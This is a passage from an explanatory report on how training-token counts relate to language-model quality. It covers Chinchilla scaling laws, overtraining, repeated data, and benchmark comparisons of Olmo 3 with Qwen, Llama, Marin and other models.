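These figures are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants in 2022 on DeepMind's own corpus and tokenizer, and 36 trillion tokens is 72 times as many as in their longest runs. Their three methods for estimating the optimal split of compute also disagreed, giving 1.5 trillion, 1.7 trillion and, with the formula, 4.1 trillion tokens for a model with 67 billion parameters. Rounding the formula's exponents to two decimals, as above, raises its optimum to about 7.3 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication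 attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, also questions the published constants and their confidence intervals.

### How regular the curves are when the recipe stays fixed

A scaling law predicts a large model's loss much more accurately when researchers fit it to small models trained with the same data and recipe. The clearest public example is Marin's Delphi, a suite of open models modelled on Pythia. The models were trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs and share one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, one tokenizer, one architecture and one rule for setting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The team fitted a scaling law to the small models and registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the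 forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than training the largest model.

By the Chinchilla formula, reducing the loss by 0.2% at that size takes about 7% more tokens. A forecast this precise could in principle reveal a 10 or 20% improvement in sample efficiency, provided nothing else changed.

Marin's next two large runs were mixture-of-experts models, and both came within 1% of the team's loss targets. Dial cautions that their losses aren't comparable. The second run, Snowball, had more code in its training mix, and code is easier to predict than prose, so its loss was lower for a reason unrelated to how well it learned. Models from different laboratories usually differ in data, tokenizer, architecture and learning-rate schedule, so the regularity of each laboratory's own curves doesn't help much in comparing them.

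### Why near-equal scores are weak evidence

On a curve this flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a big difference in tokens. In the worked example, a model at 36 trillion tokens that somehow ended up 0.01 better or worse, about half a per cent, would look as if it had seen roughly 1.7 times as many or as few tokens. Chai and Xiong ran into the same problem when they tried to read the value of repeated text off a fitted law: where the curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss shifts the answer substantially. (Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, therefore measured the curves directly.)

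If a 32-billion-parameter model matches a rival of the same size after a sixth of the tokens, it has made up about 0.04 in loss. This can be described as being six times more sample-efficient or as having 2% lower loss at the same token count, though the first sounds far more impressive. Cleaner text, a better optimiser or a slightly better architecture could plausibly account for the 2%. Benchmarks may not show such a small difference clearly. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will often score a point or two above or below that by luck, and on an easy test a gap of 0.04 in loss may not move the score by much more.

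A near-tie therefore doesn't establish that the model trained on fewer tokens learned unusually well from each one. Its score may be close to what the curve implies, with the remaining difference too small for the test to detect.

### Where a small gap in loss still shows

The last 30 trillion tokens may be worth training on even if they lower the loss only slightly, because loss is an average over all tokens and the ones that matter most to a user may be a tiny share of them. Suppose one token in 200 completes a rare fact, such as the name of a minor river, and longer training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 10% to 50%. The loss falls by ln(5)/200, or about 0.008. That is less than a fifth of the gap in the worked example, but the model now gets half of these facts right, where before it usually got them wrong.

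Chinchilla and Gopher show something similar in real models.

| Test | Gopher (300 billion tokens) | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on web text, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.691 | 0.667 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Natural Questions, five examples in the prompt | 24.5% | 31.5% |
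| TriviaQA (trivia from memory), five examples | 63.6% | 73.2% |

Chinchilla's error was 3.5% lower than Gopher's on web text, and 3 to 7% lower on 16 of the 19 kinds of text tested. Its recall of facts was 7 to 10 points better, but its common-sense scores barely changed. The extra tokens may not explain all of these differences, because Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size and had a better optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the text-prediction results, since a model trained on four times the data is more likely to have seen the test passages. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic, although this could be chance because each subject has so few questions.

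Hard problems also amplify small differences because a solution fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step solution 36% of the time. At 96% per step, it completes 44%.

Accuracy can also hide progress. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the Delphi models score near chance on benchmarks even though the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts benchmark scores by first predicting these probabilities, then converting them into accuracy with a curve fitted to other models. Progress is also uneven across kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which covers 255 models, 85 trained on each of three corpora, notes that a smooth average can conceal kinds of text that improve much faster or slower than the rest.

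### Why developers go far past the optimum

Because small models are cheaper to run, developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's data, the open model BLOOM had about 2 tokens per parameter in 2022, and Qwen 2.5 32B had 554 two years later.

In the worked example, the 139-billion-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOPs to train than the smaller model, which is trained on more tokens. But a model needs roughly 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes in use, so the larger model uses an extra 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. After about 9 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used less compute in total. A service with 100 million daily users, each sending ten requests of 1,000 tokens, would process that many in about nine days.

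*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost of using a model to the Chinchilla law. It concludes that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the original rule suggests. The team also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, laws fitted only to models with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes. If the same holds for the Chinchilla constants, the real gap between 6 and 36 trillion tokens is smaller than 0.043.

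Newer ways of using models strengthen the case for small ones. Developers now often have a model attempt a problem many times and keep a correct answer if there is one. A model that solves a problem with probability p will succeed at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten tries at 20% succeed 89% of the time. For the same compute, a model five times as large gets two tries, and at 40% each they succeed 64% of the time. (This assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer, which is easy for code with tests and harder for an essay.)

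In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) built this into a scaling law that chooses parameters, tokens and number of tries together. They fitted it to 106 checkpoints and found that the best models were much smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule of 20 suggests. They trained some of these models, which beat the Chinchilla-style ones with the same inference compute. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for large models extrapolate far beyond the data.

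### Can too many tokens do harm?

Base models keep improving with more pretraining, but the assistants made from them may not. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the Allen Institute's OLMo-1B and gave each the same instruction training, using the best learning rate for each. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction training, though, the 3-trillion checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion one on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks, which put it roughly level with a 1.5-trillion checkpoint. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", which is a strong term for a loss of 2 or 3%.

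The effect didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters may explain this, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for that model, and the smaller one had more than 2,000 when the harm began. SmolLM3 had 3,700, well above the level at which the smaller model was harmed.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models (15 to 90 million parameters) from scratch on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in training, the base model improves faster than this fragility grows, so the model with added noise still gets better. Later, the fragility grows faster, and error after adding noise rises again. Instruction training also changes the weights, and with large enough steps it produced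 the same U-shaped curve.

The main alternative explanation is the learning rate. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, and the OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so later checkpoints had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured the fragility of five models with public checkpoints. Two of them, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their fragility stayed flat during that period, even as the token count grew, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, how much the model forgot during instruction training jumped at the same point. They also found that smaller steps during instruction training preserved more of the base model's abilities.

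This is good evidence that the token count alone doesn't cause the fragility, but it isn't conclusive. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the falling learning rate and fragility is correlational, and most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their explanation also doesn't easily fit Springer's small models. In those runs the learning rate always fell to zero, whatever the token budget, yet the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. A longer run spends longer at low learning rates, which might reconcile the two results, but neither group tested this directly.

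The harm from long pretraining seems avoidable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the penalty shrank when training moved gradually, rather than abruptly, from pretraining text to instructions. Mixing some pretraining text into the instruction data also helped. Roberts and colleagues also found long-trained models harder to fine-tune, but in their experiments those models kept their advantage after fine-tuning.

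Comparisons between models are more informative when they include base models as well as assistants. If an assistant matches a rival that was trained on more tokens, part of the reason may be that the rival lost more performance in post-training.

### Reading the same text again

Large token counts often include repeats, so it matters how much a repeated token is worth. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went four times through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of new text that a repeated corpus is worth:

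equivalent new tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats, so R is 3 for four passes.

| Passes through the corpus | Equivalent new text, in corpus lengths |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

After about 16 passes over the data, further repetition adds little. Repetition can still greatly help developers who have very little text. With a corpus of 100 million tokens, roughly what is left after filtering web text in Basque or Slovenian, training a much larger model for many passes cut the loss by more than half compared with training a standard-size model for one pass. This took about 7,000 times as much compute.

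Some earlier researchers had found repetition harmful, especially for larger models. Chai and Xiong explain much of the disagreement. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and compared each repeated run with runs on new text. If one billion tokens read twice gave the same loss as 1.9 billion new ones, each repeated token would be worth 0.9 new tokens. On a second pass, each repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens at every budget. With eight passes, each repeated token was worth zero or less to models trained on 5 tokens per parameter, and about 0.65 new tokens to models trained on 300.

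Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes at low budgets and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Larger models tolerated repetition worse mainly when the corpus stayed the same size. On a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in step with the model, the best number barely changed.

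They also found that the cost of repetition, the increase in loss compared with the same number of new tokens, followed a simple rule:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × [(passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens]^1.07 bits per byte

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, of which 20 to 40 trillion might be unique. With 20 trillion unique tokens, and counting all 552 billion parameters, the rule gives an extra loss of about 0.0006 bits per byte, less than a third of the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong could reliably measure. This estimate is rough because they fitted the rule to small models of a different design. Still, it suggests that for a model with this much text per parameter, the total token count predicts loss about as well whether it trained on the corpus once or twice.

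That holds only if the repeats are spread out. With the same total number of tokens, training on the corpus one chunk at a time and repeating each chunk before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, many times more than any other difference mentioned here. Concentrating the repeats on a few documents was also worse than spreading them evenly, and highly predictable text became less useful faster than varied text.

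The Chinchilla formula also fails when data is repeated. It keeps the effects of model size and data in separate terms, but with repeated data the two interact, as in the fixed-corpus experiment above. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff's formula cannot represent this because it never gives repeats a negative value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed a law that links the two terms and fits such runs substantially better. They also tried to get more out of a limited corpus by sometimes hiding random parts of the earlier text when the model predicts the next token. They estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

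## Have models trained on fewer tokens matched models trained on more?

Several models have scored about as well as rivals trained on two to six times as many tokens, but usually only on some kinds of benchmark. These partial matches fit the Chinchilla formula, which predicts only a small difference in loss at such ratios. The size of the remaining gap depends largely on whether the benchmark tests reasoning, reading, factual recall or code.

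### Early comparisons with Llama

Researchers trained OpenLM-7B in 2023 to try out a new training codebase. LAION's *Introducing OpenLM* (2023) reports that it performed similarly to Meta's LLaMA-7B after 1.25 trillion tokens, but LLaMA-7B was trained on only 1 trillion, according to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025). OpenLM-7B also used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, so at Dolma's ratio of 1.15, its count is equivalent to about 1.4 trillion LLaMA tokens. Despite the extra tokens, OpenLM-7B averaged 61% on eleven tests against 64% for LLaMA-7B, and equalled or beat it on only four. The widest gap was on Jeopardy, where it scored 21% against 33%.

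Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, described a real saving. They trained K2-65B (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) on 1.4 trillion tokens and found that it rivalled Llama 2 70B, which had 2 trillion. It did better than Llama 2 on mathematics, code and medical questions. They put the saving in compute at about 35%, and the usual formula agrees:

- K2-65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs
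- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs

If Meta's later figure of 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 is correct, the saving falls to 28%. The Chinchilla formula also predicts only a small disadvantage for K2-65B, with a loss about 0.9% higher than Llama 2 70B's.

The difference in tokens was much larger for DCLM-7B. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of filtering a web crawl, then trained this 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best mixture, with some code and mathematical text added. They compared it with other models on MMLU, on the average of 22 core tests and on the average of a full set of 53, with both averages rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

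| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU | 22 core tests | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| DCLM, small run | 0.28 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| MAP-Neo 7B | 4.5 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| DCLM-7B | 2.6 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |

DCLM-7B scored 2.5 points below Llama 3 8B on MMLU and within a point of it on both averages. It was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion by Meta's count, or 5.8 times as many. Multiplying each token count by the model's parameters (7 billion and 8 billion) gives a compute ratio of 6.6, which matches the reported saving.

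Most of those 53 tests cover general language understanding. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their models did less well on code and mathematics because their work focused on language. DCLM-7B therefore matched Llama 3 on the skills its data favoured, but would not have matched it on programming problems.

The small DCLM run used a seventh as many tokens as Llama 2 7B, yet beat it by five points on MMLU and almost equalled it on the core tests. But Llama 2 was a year older, so the result may reflect its older recipe more than how few tokens a model needs.

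### Olmo 3 32B against Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1

Olmo 3 provides better evidence because the Allen Institute tested it against current rivals on dozens of benchmarks covering several skills. The 32-billion-parameter base model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in ordinary pretraining, then on about 0.1 trillion in midtraining (a short stage on selected data) and 0.1 trillion from long documents. Ettinger and colleagues averaged related benchmarks into five composite scores. The table compares Olmo 3 with two strong open-weight models and two open-checkpoint ones.

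| | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 5.7 | up to 18 | 15 | 6.4 | 15 |
| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOPs) | 1.1 | up to 3.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 49.3 | 39.7 |
| Code | 39.7 | 48.3 | 36.3 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 74.5 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 70.0 |
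| Multiple choice, other subjects | 85.6 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| Generative question answering | 79.8 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 75.0 |

Olmo 3 ties Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics and on the non-science questions, leads on code, and trails slightly on question answering. It was trained with 38% of the tokens and about a sixth of the compute. It clearly trails only on the science and medicine questions, by 5.6 points, and the whole gap comes from two medical tests. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, Olmo 3 scores 53.8% and Llama 72.3%. On MedMCQA, a similar test, the scores are 57.6% and 67.8%. Both models average 87% on the other three tests in the group, which cover school and university science.

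Qwen 2.5 32B is a harder rival. It has the same number of parameters and up to 3.2 times the tokens, and it leads on four of the five composites. Its lead on mathematics is only 2.8 points, but that average conceals a large difference between the individual tests:

| Test | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic (the same kind of problem with names and numbers changed) | 61.2 | 56.2 |
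| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 56.7 |

Olmo 3 and Qwen are level on ordinary word problems (GSM8K), Olmo 3 does better on the altered ones, and Qwen is 13 points ahead on competition problems (MATH). Whether a third of the tokens was enough for Olmo 3 to match Qwen in mathematics therefore depends on the benchmark.

Olmo 3's 11-point lead on question answering is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes mostly from three of the composite's nine tests, in which the model reads a passage and writes an answer. On one of them, CoQA, Qwen 2.5 scores 40.4%, but it scores 96.8% when the same material comes with answer options. Google's Gemma 3 27B goes from 12.4% to 95.8%. These models can evidently identify the right answers but don't write them in the form that the scoring program accepts. On the other six tests, Olmo 3 averages 78.1 and Qwen 2.5 averages 76.3.

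### What the held-out benchmarks add

A team that checks its progress on certain benchmarks throughout development will tend to choose recipes that suit them, even if no test question enters the training data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore set aside four benchmarks and ran Olmo 3 on them only after its release.

| Held-out test | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options) | 49.7 | 61.1 | 50.4 |
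| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 77.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| LBPP (Python programming) | 21.8 | 40.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepMind Math (computer-generated exercises) | 29.6 | 40.7 | 40.3 |

Qwen 2.5 leads Olmo 3 on all four benchmarks, by 3.5 to 18.5 points, and on three of them the gap is wider than on any of the main composites. Compared with Llama 3.1 70B, Olmo 3 is 10 points ahead on programming, level on MMLU Pro, slightly behind on the puzzles and 11 points behind on the mathematics exercises, although the two models tied on the main mathematics composite.

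The main benchmarks may overstate Olmo 3's ability, or the held-out tests may be harder, which would make small differences in ability show up more. The MATH result supports the second explanation, at least for Qwen, because MATH was part of the main suite and Qwen's lead there (12.9 points) is about the same as on DeepMind Math (11.1). The tests are held out only for Olmo 3. Alibaba could have used MMLU Pro while developing Qwen 2.5, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Olmo 3.

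The held-out scores give a clearer comparison of these two models than the composites do. Olmo 3, which was trained on at least a third as much text as Qwen 2.5, matched it only on reading and school-level mathematics.

### Olmo 3 7B against Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B

Alibaba released the base version of Qwen 3 8B but not of Qwen 3 32B, so Olmo 3 can be compared with a Qwen 3 base model only at the smaller size. Alibaba's 36-trillion-token corpus applies to Qwen 3 8B too, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) assumes in its list of training budgets. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens, a sixth as many.

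| | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 6.1 | 15 | 36 |
| Mathematics | 54.7 | 36.9 | 67.2 |
| Code | 30.7 | 21.2 | 46.1 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.4 | 69.0 | 78.8 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Generative question answering | 72.5 | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| MMLU Pro (held out) | 37.3 | 37.4 | 50.3 |
| BBH (held out) | 63.5 | 63.0 | 76.5 |
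| LBPP (held out) | 17.1 | 9.1 | 25.7 |
| DeepMind Math (held out) | 23.7 | 24.1 | 47.7 |

Olmo 3 7B matches or beats Llama 3.1 8B on nearly every test with 40% of the tokens, and the held-out results are consistent with the main ones. This is probably the strongest case in which fewer tokens were enough. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 and Olmo 3 from November 2025, so newer techniques had 16 months to raise the score a model can reach with a given number of tokens.

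Olmo 3 7B trails Qwen 3 8B by 12 to 15 points on mathematics, code and science questions, and by 24 on DeepMind Math. It is slightly ahead only on question answering. Qwen 3 8B is about a fifth larger and was trained on more tokens, but by the Chinchilla formula these two advantages together should reduce the loss by only a few per cent. Either a reduction that small raises these scores a lot, or Alibaba's recipe is also better for reasons unrelated to the token count, and the scores don't show which.

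### Olmo 3 Think and Qwen 3 32B

Olmo 3 Think 32B is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues state that it narrows the gap to Qwen 3 32B "while training on roughly 6x fewer tokens". Their results are for Olmo 3.1 Think, a version with additional reinforcement learning.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
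| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (recalled facts) | 30.9 | 30.7 |

Across all 16 tests in the comparison, Olmo averages 75.9 and Qwen 75.1, though Qwen leads on nine tests and Olmo on seven. Olmo's slight lead in the average depends on the two instruction-following tests. Without them, Qwen leads 77.0 to 75.2. It is therefore fair to call the assistants close overall, though each leads by a wide margin on some tests.

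Some of those differences are more reliable than others. AIME has 30 problems a year, so Olmo's seven-point lead on the 2025 edition is about two problems, and the models are level on the 2024 edition. The shortest common version of GPQA has 198 questions, so Qwen's lead of almost 10 points would be about 19 questions. That gap is harder to attribute to luck, and GPQA requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning.

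The token ratio is less certain than the scores. It is 6.3 if Alibaba used the family's whole 36-trillion-token corpus for Qwen 3 32B. But Alibaba built Qwen 3 for 119 languages and dialects, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining text is overwhelmingly English, and the tests in this comparison are in English or in programming languages. Tokens of Thai or Swahili count towards the 36 trillion without doing much for an English logic puzzle. Alibaba has not published the share of other languages, so the effect can only be illustrated:

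| Share of Qwen 3's tokens in other languages | Remaining tokens (trillions) | Ratio to Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 6.3 |
| A quarter | 27 | 4.7 |
| Half | 18 | 3.2 |

These ratios overcorrect if text in other languages helps a model in English, as it probably does for mathematics and science. The fair ratio would then lie between the first row and the row for the true share.

The larger problem is that neither token count includes post-training. After the original release, the Allen Institute continued Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 H100 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens had taken about 977,000 chip-hours, so this extension added about 12% to the pretraining chip time without adding any tokens to the reported count. The team also trained Olmo 3 Think on example solutions that other models had written.

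Comparing base models would show how much of the near-tie comes from pretraining, but Alibaba never released a base version of Qwen 3 32B. The closest available comparison is between the smaller base models, where Qwen 3 was far ahead with the same sixfold difference in training tokens. If the gap is similar at 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3's post-training must have closed most of it. Alternatively, the larger Olmo 3 base model may be stronger relative to its Qwen counterpart than the smaller one is. Either way, the results support the claim that a developer can build a reasoning model competitive with Qwen 3 32B from a base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but not the broader, more common claim that the Olmo team's pretraining recipe gets six times as much out of each token.

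### More tokens and lower scores

Apertus 70B is the clearest case of a model trained on more tokens scoring lower than one trained on fewer. The Swiss AI Initiative trained it on 2.6 times as many tokens as Olmo 3 32B, with more than twice the parameters and almost six times the compute, but it scores lower on all five composites. It is furthest behind on mathematics (22 points) and code (16 points), and about 5 points behind on science questions and question answering. It scores slightly higher on Jeopardy, at 77.2% to 75.3%.

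Language coverage explains part of this. The Swiss AI Initiative gave about 40% of the corpus to languages other than English, and that text does not raise scores on these benchmarks. But the other 60% is still 9 trillion tokens, 50% more than Olmo 3's total, so the extra text did not produce better English scores. Comparing token counts is not very informative for models with such different aims, and a test of Swiss German or Romansh would presumably reverse the ranking.

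Marin 32B was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than Olmo 3 32B, with about the same compute. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin beat Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 evaluations. On the 19 tests in Marin's own model card, it averages 65.2%, against 68.1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Marin scores higher on eight of them, all tests of common sense, reading or elementary science, while Qwen is ahead on every test that involves mathematics, programming or specialist knowledge.

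Marin's card and the Allen Institute's results include several of the same models, and the scores can differ a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the card gives:

- Marin 32B: 42.7%
- Gemma 3 27B: 17.6%

On the same benchmark, Ettinger and colleagues measured:

- Marin 32B: 52.3%
- Gemma 3 27B: 62.1%

Marin scores far higher than Gemma on code in the first list and far lower in the second. The Marin project warns that its scores may differ from other evaluations because prompts and formats vary. Base models are especially sensitive to this because they haven't been trained to answer in a set form. In the Allen Institute's results, one small Nvidia model gets 82.3% on GSM8K and 4.5% on MATH, while a larger model in the same line gets 68.3% on MATH in Marin's results. A claim that two models match should rest on scores from one evaluation setup, and even then a low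 score can come from how the answers are formatted.

Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that the base model of Snowball, Marin's newer mixture-of-experts model, beats Marin 32B on the tests in the older model's launch card.

| | Marin 32B | Snowball |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 6.4 | 10 |
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 67 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 2 billion |
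| Training compute (FLOPs) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Snowball needed 56% more training tokens than Marin 32B, but its final score was no worse and it used compute about ten times as efficiently.

The factor of ten probably overstates the improvement, because Marin 32B had problems during training. Marin's retrospective describes unstable loss roughly 70,000 to 80,000 steps into training. The team then tried a different optimiser and finally changed the architecture mid-run. A smooth run on the same 6.4 trillion tokens might have produced a better model.

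Feuer also compared the post-trained Snowball with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Across Marin's set of benchmarks, Snowball's average rank was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93, where lower is better. The two are statistically tied, since ranks must differ by at least 4.14 to be distinguishable. OpenAI has not published a token count for gpt-oss, so the two models' token counts can't be compared.

### The same data with a different architecture

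In each of these comparisons, the two models differed in their training data as well as their token counts. The Allen Institute also ran a comparison that kept the data the same. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a close copy of Olmo 3 7B on up to 6 trillion tokens of the same pretraining text, but replaced three of every four attention layers with recurrent ones. An attention layer compares each token directly with earlier ones, while a recurrent layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the original has 6.8 billion.

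The hybrid reached Olmo 3 7B's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. So it was about 1.5 times as sample-efficient by one measure and twice as efficient by the other, in the same pair of runs. Other tests gave different results again:

| | Olmo 3 7B after main pretraining | Hybrid after main pretraining | Olmo 3 7B after midtraining | Hybrid after midtraining |
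|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Generative question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

At the end of main pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple choice but behind on code and question answering. By its code score, it had saved no tokens. After midtraining it led on all five composites, but part of that lead may have come from changes to the midtraining itself. Merrill and colleagues merged two separate midtraining runs for the hybrid, followed the data recipe of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and doubled the batch size.

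This pair of models is the best evidence that one model can match another on substantially fewer tokens, because little else differs between them. One was trained on 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as the other. The larger ratios, such as the 5.8 for DCLM-7B, come from comparisons in which the data, the date and the developer all differed.

### Which skills follow the token count

The Allen Institute's results for small models compare seven models of similar size on individual skills. Most of their token counts appear above. Marin's retrospective gives 12.75 trillion tokens for its 8B model, and the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3 7B, on about 4 trillion.

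| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Word problems (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Reading, multiple choice (SQuAD) | Trivia (Jeopardy) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.1 | 16.3 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 43.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.1 | 75.5 | 49.1 | 96.9 | 60.4 | 41.8 |
| Marin 8B | 12.75 | 60.9 | 31.6 | 96.5 | 72.7 | 47.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 15 | 48.2 | 21.6 | 91.3 | 70.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 56.4 | 40.4 | 94.4 | 70.9 | 53.7 |
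| Qwen 2.5 7B | up to 18 | 79.9 | 66.1 | 96.4 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 84.5 | 71.7 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 62.1 |

Models trained on fewer tokens match those trained on more most reliably on reading tests. In SQuAD, the answer is in the passage, and every model scores above 90% when it can choose from options, whether it was trained on 4 trillion tokens or 36 trillion. Those scores are close to the maximum, so the test couldn't show a difference even if there were one. Scores on common-sense tests also change little with more tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 7B, but the average over seven tests of common sense, reading and school science rose only from 69.0% to 72.0%, based on the scores in *Scaling with Collapse*. By contrast, Li and colleagues measured a 20-point rise in MMLU between the same two models.

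Scores on math word problems depend more on the training recipe than on the total number of tokens. Olmo 3 7B beats Marin, Apertus and Llama by 15 to 27 points with half their tokens or fewer, and only the two Qwen models do better. Word problems are the area where models trained on fewer tokens most often match those trained on more, and the late stages of training explain much of this. In the Olmo runs above, midtraining more than doubled the mathematics scores with under 2% of the tokens. But Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 keep a clear lead on harder competition problems at both sizes, at least among base models.

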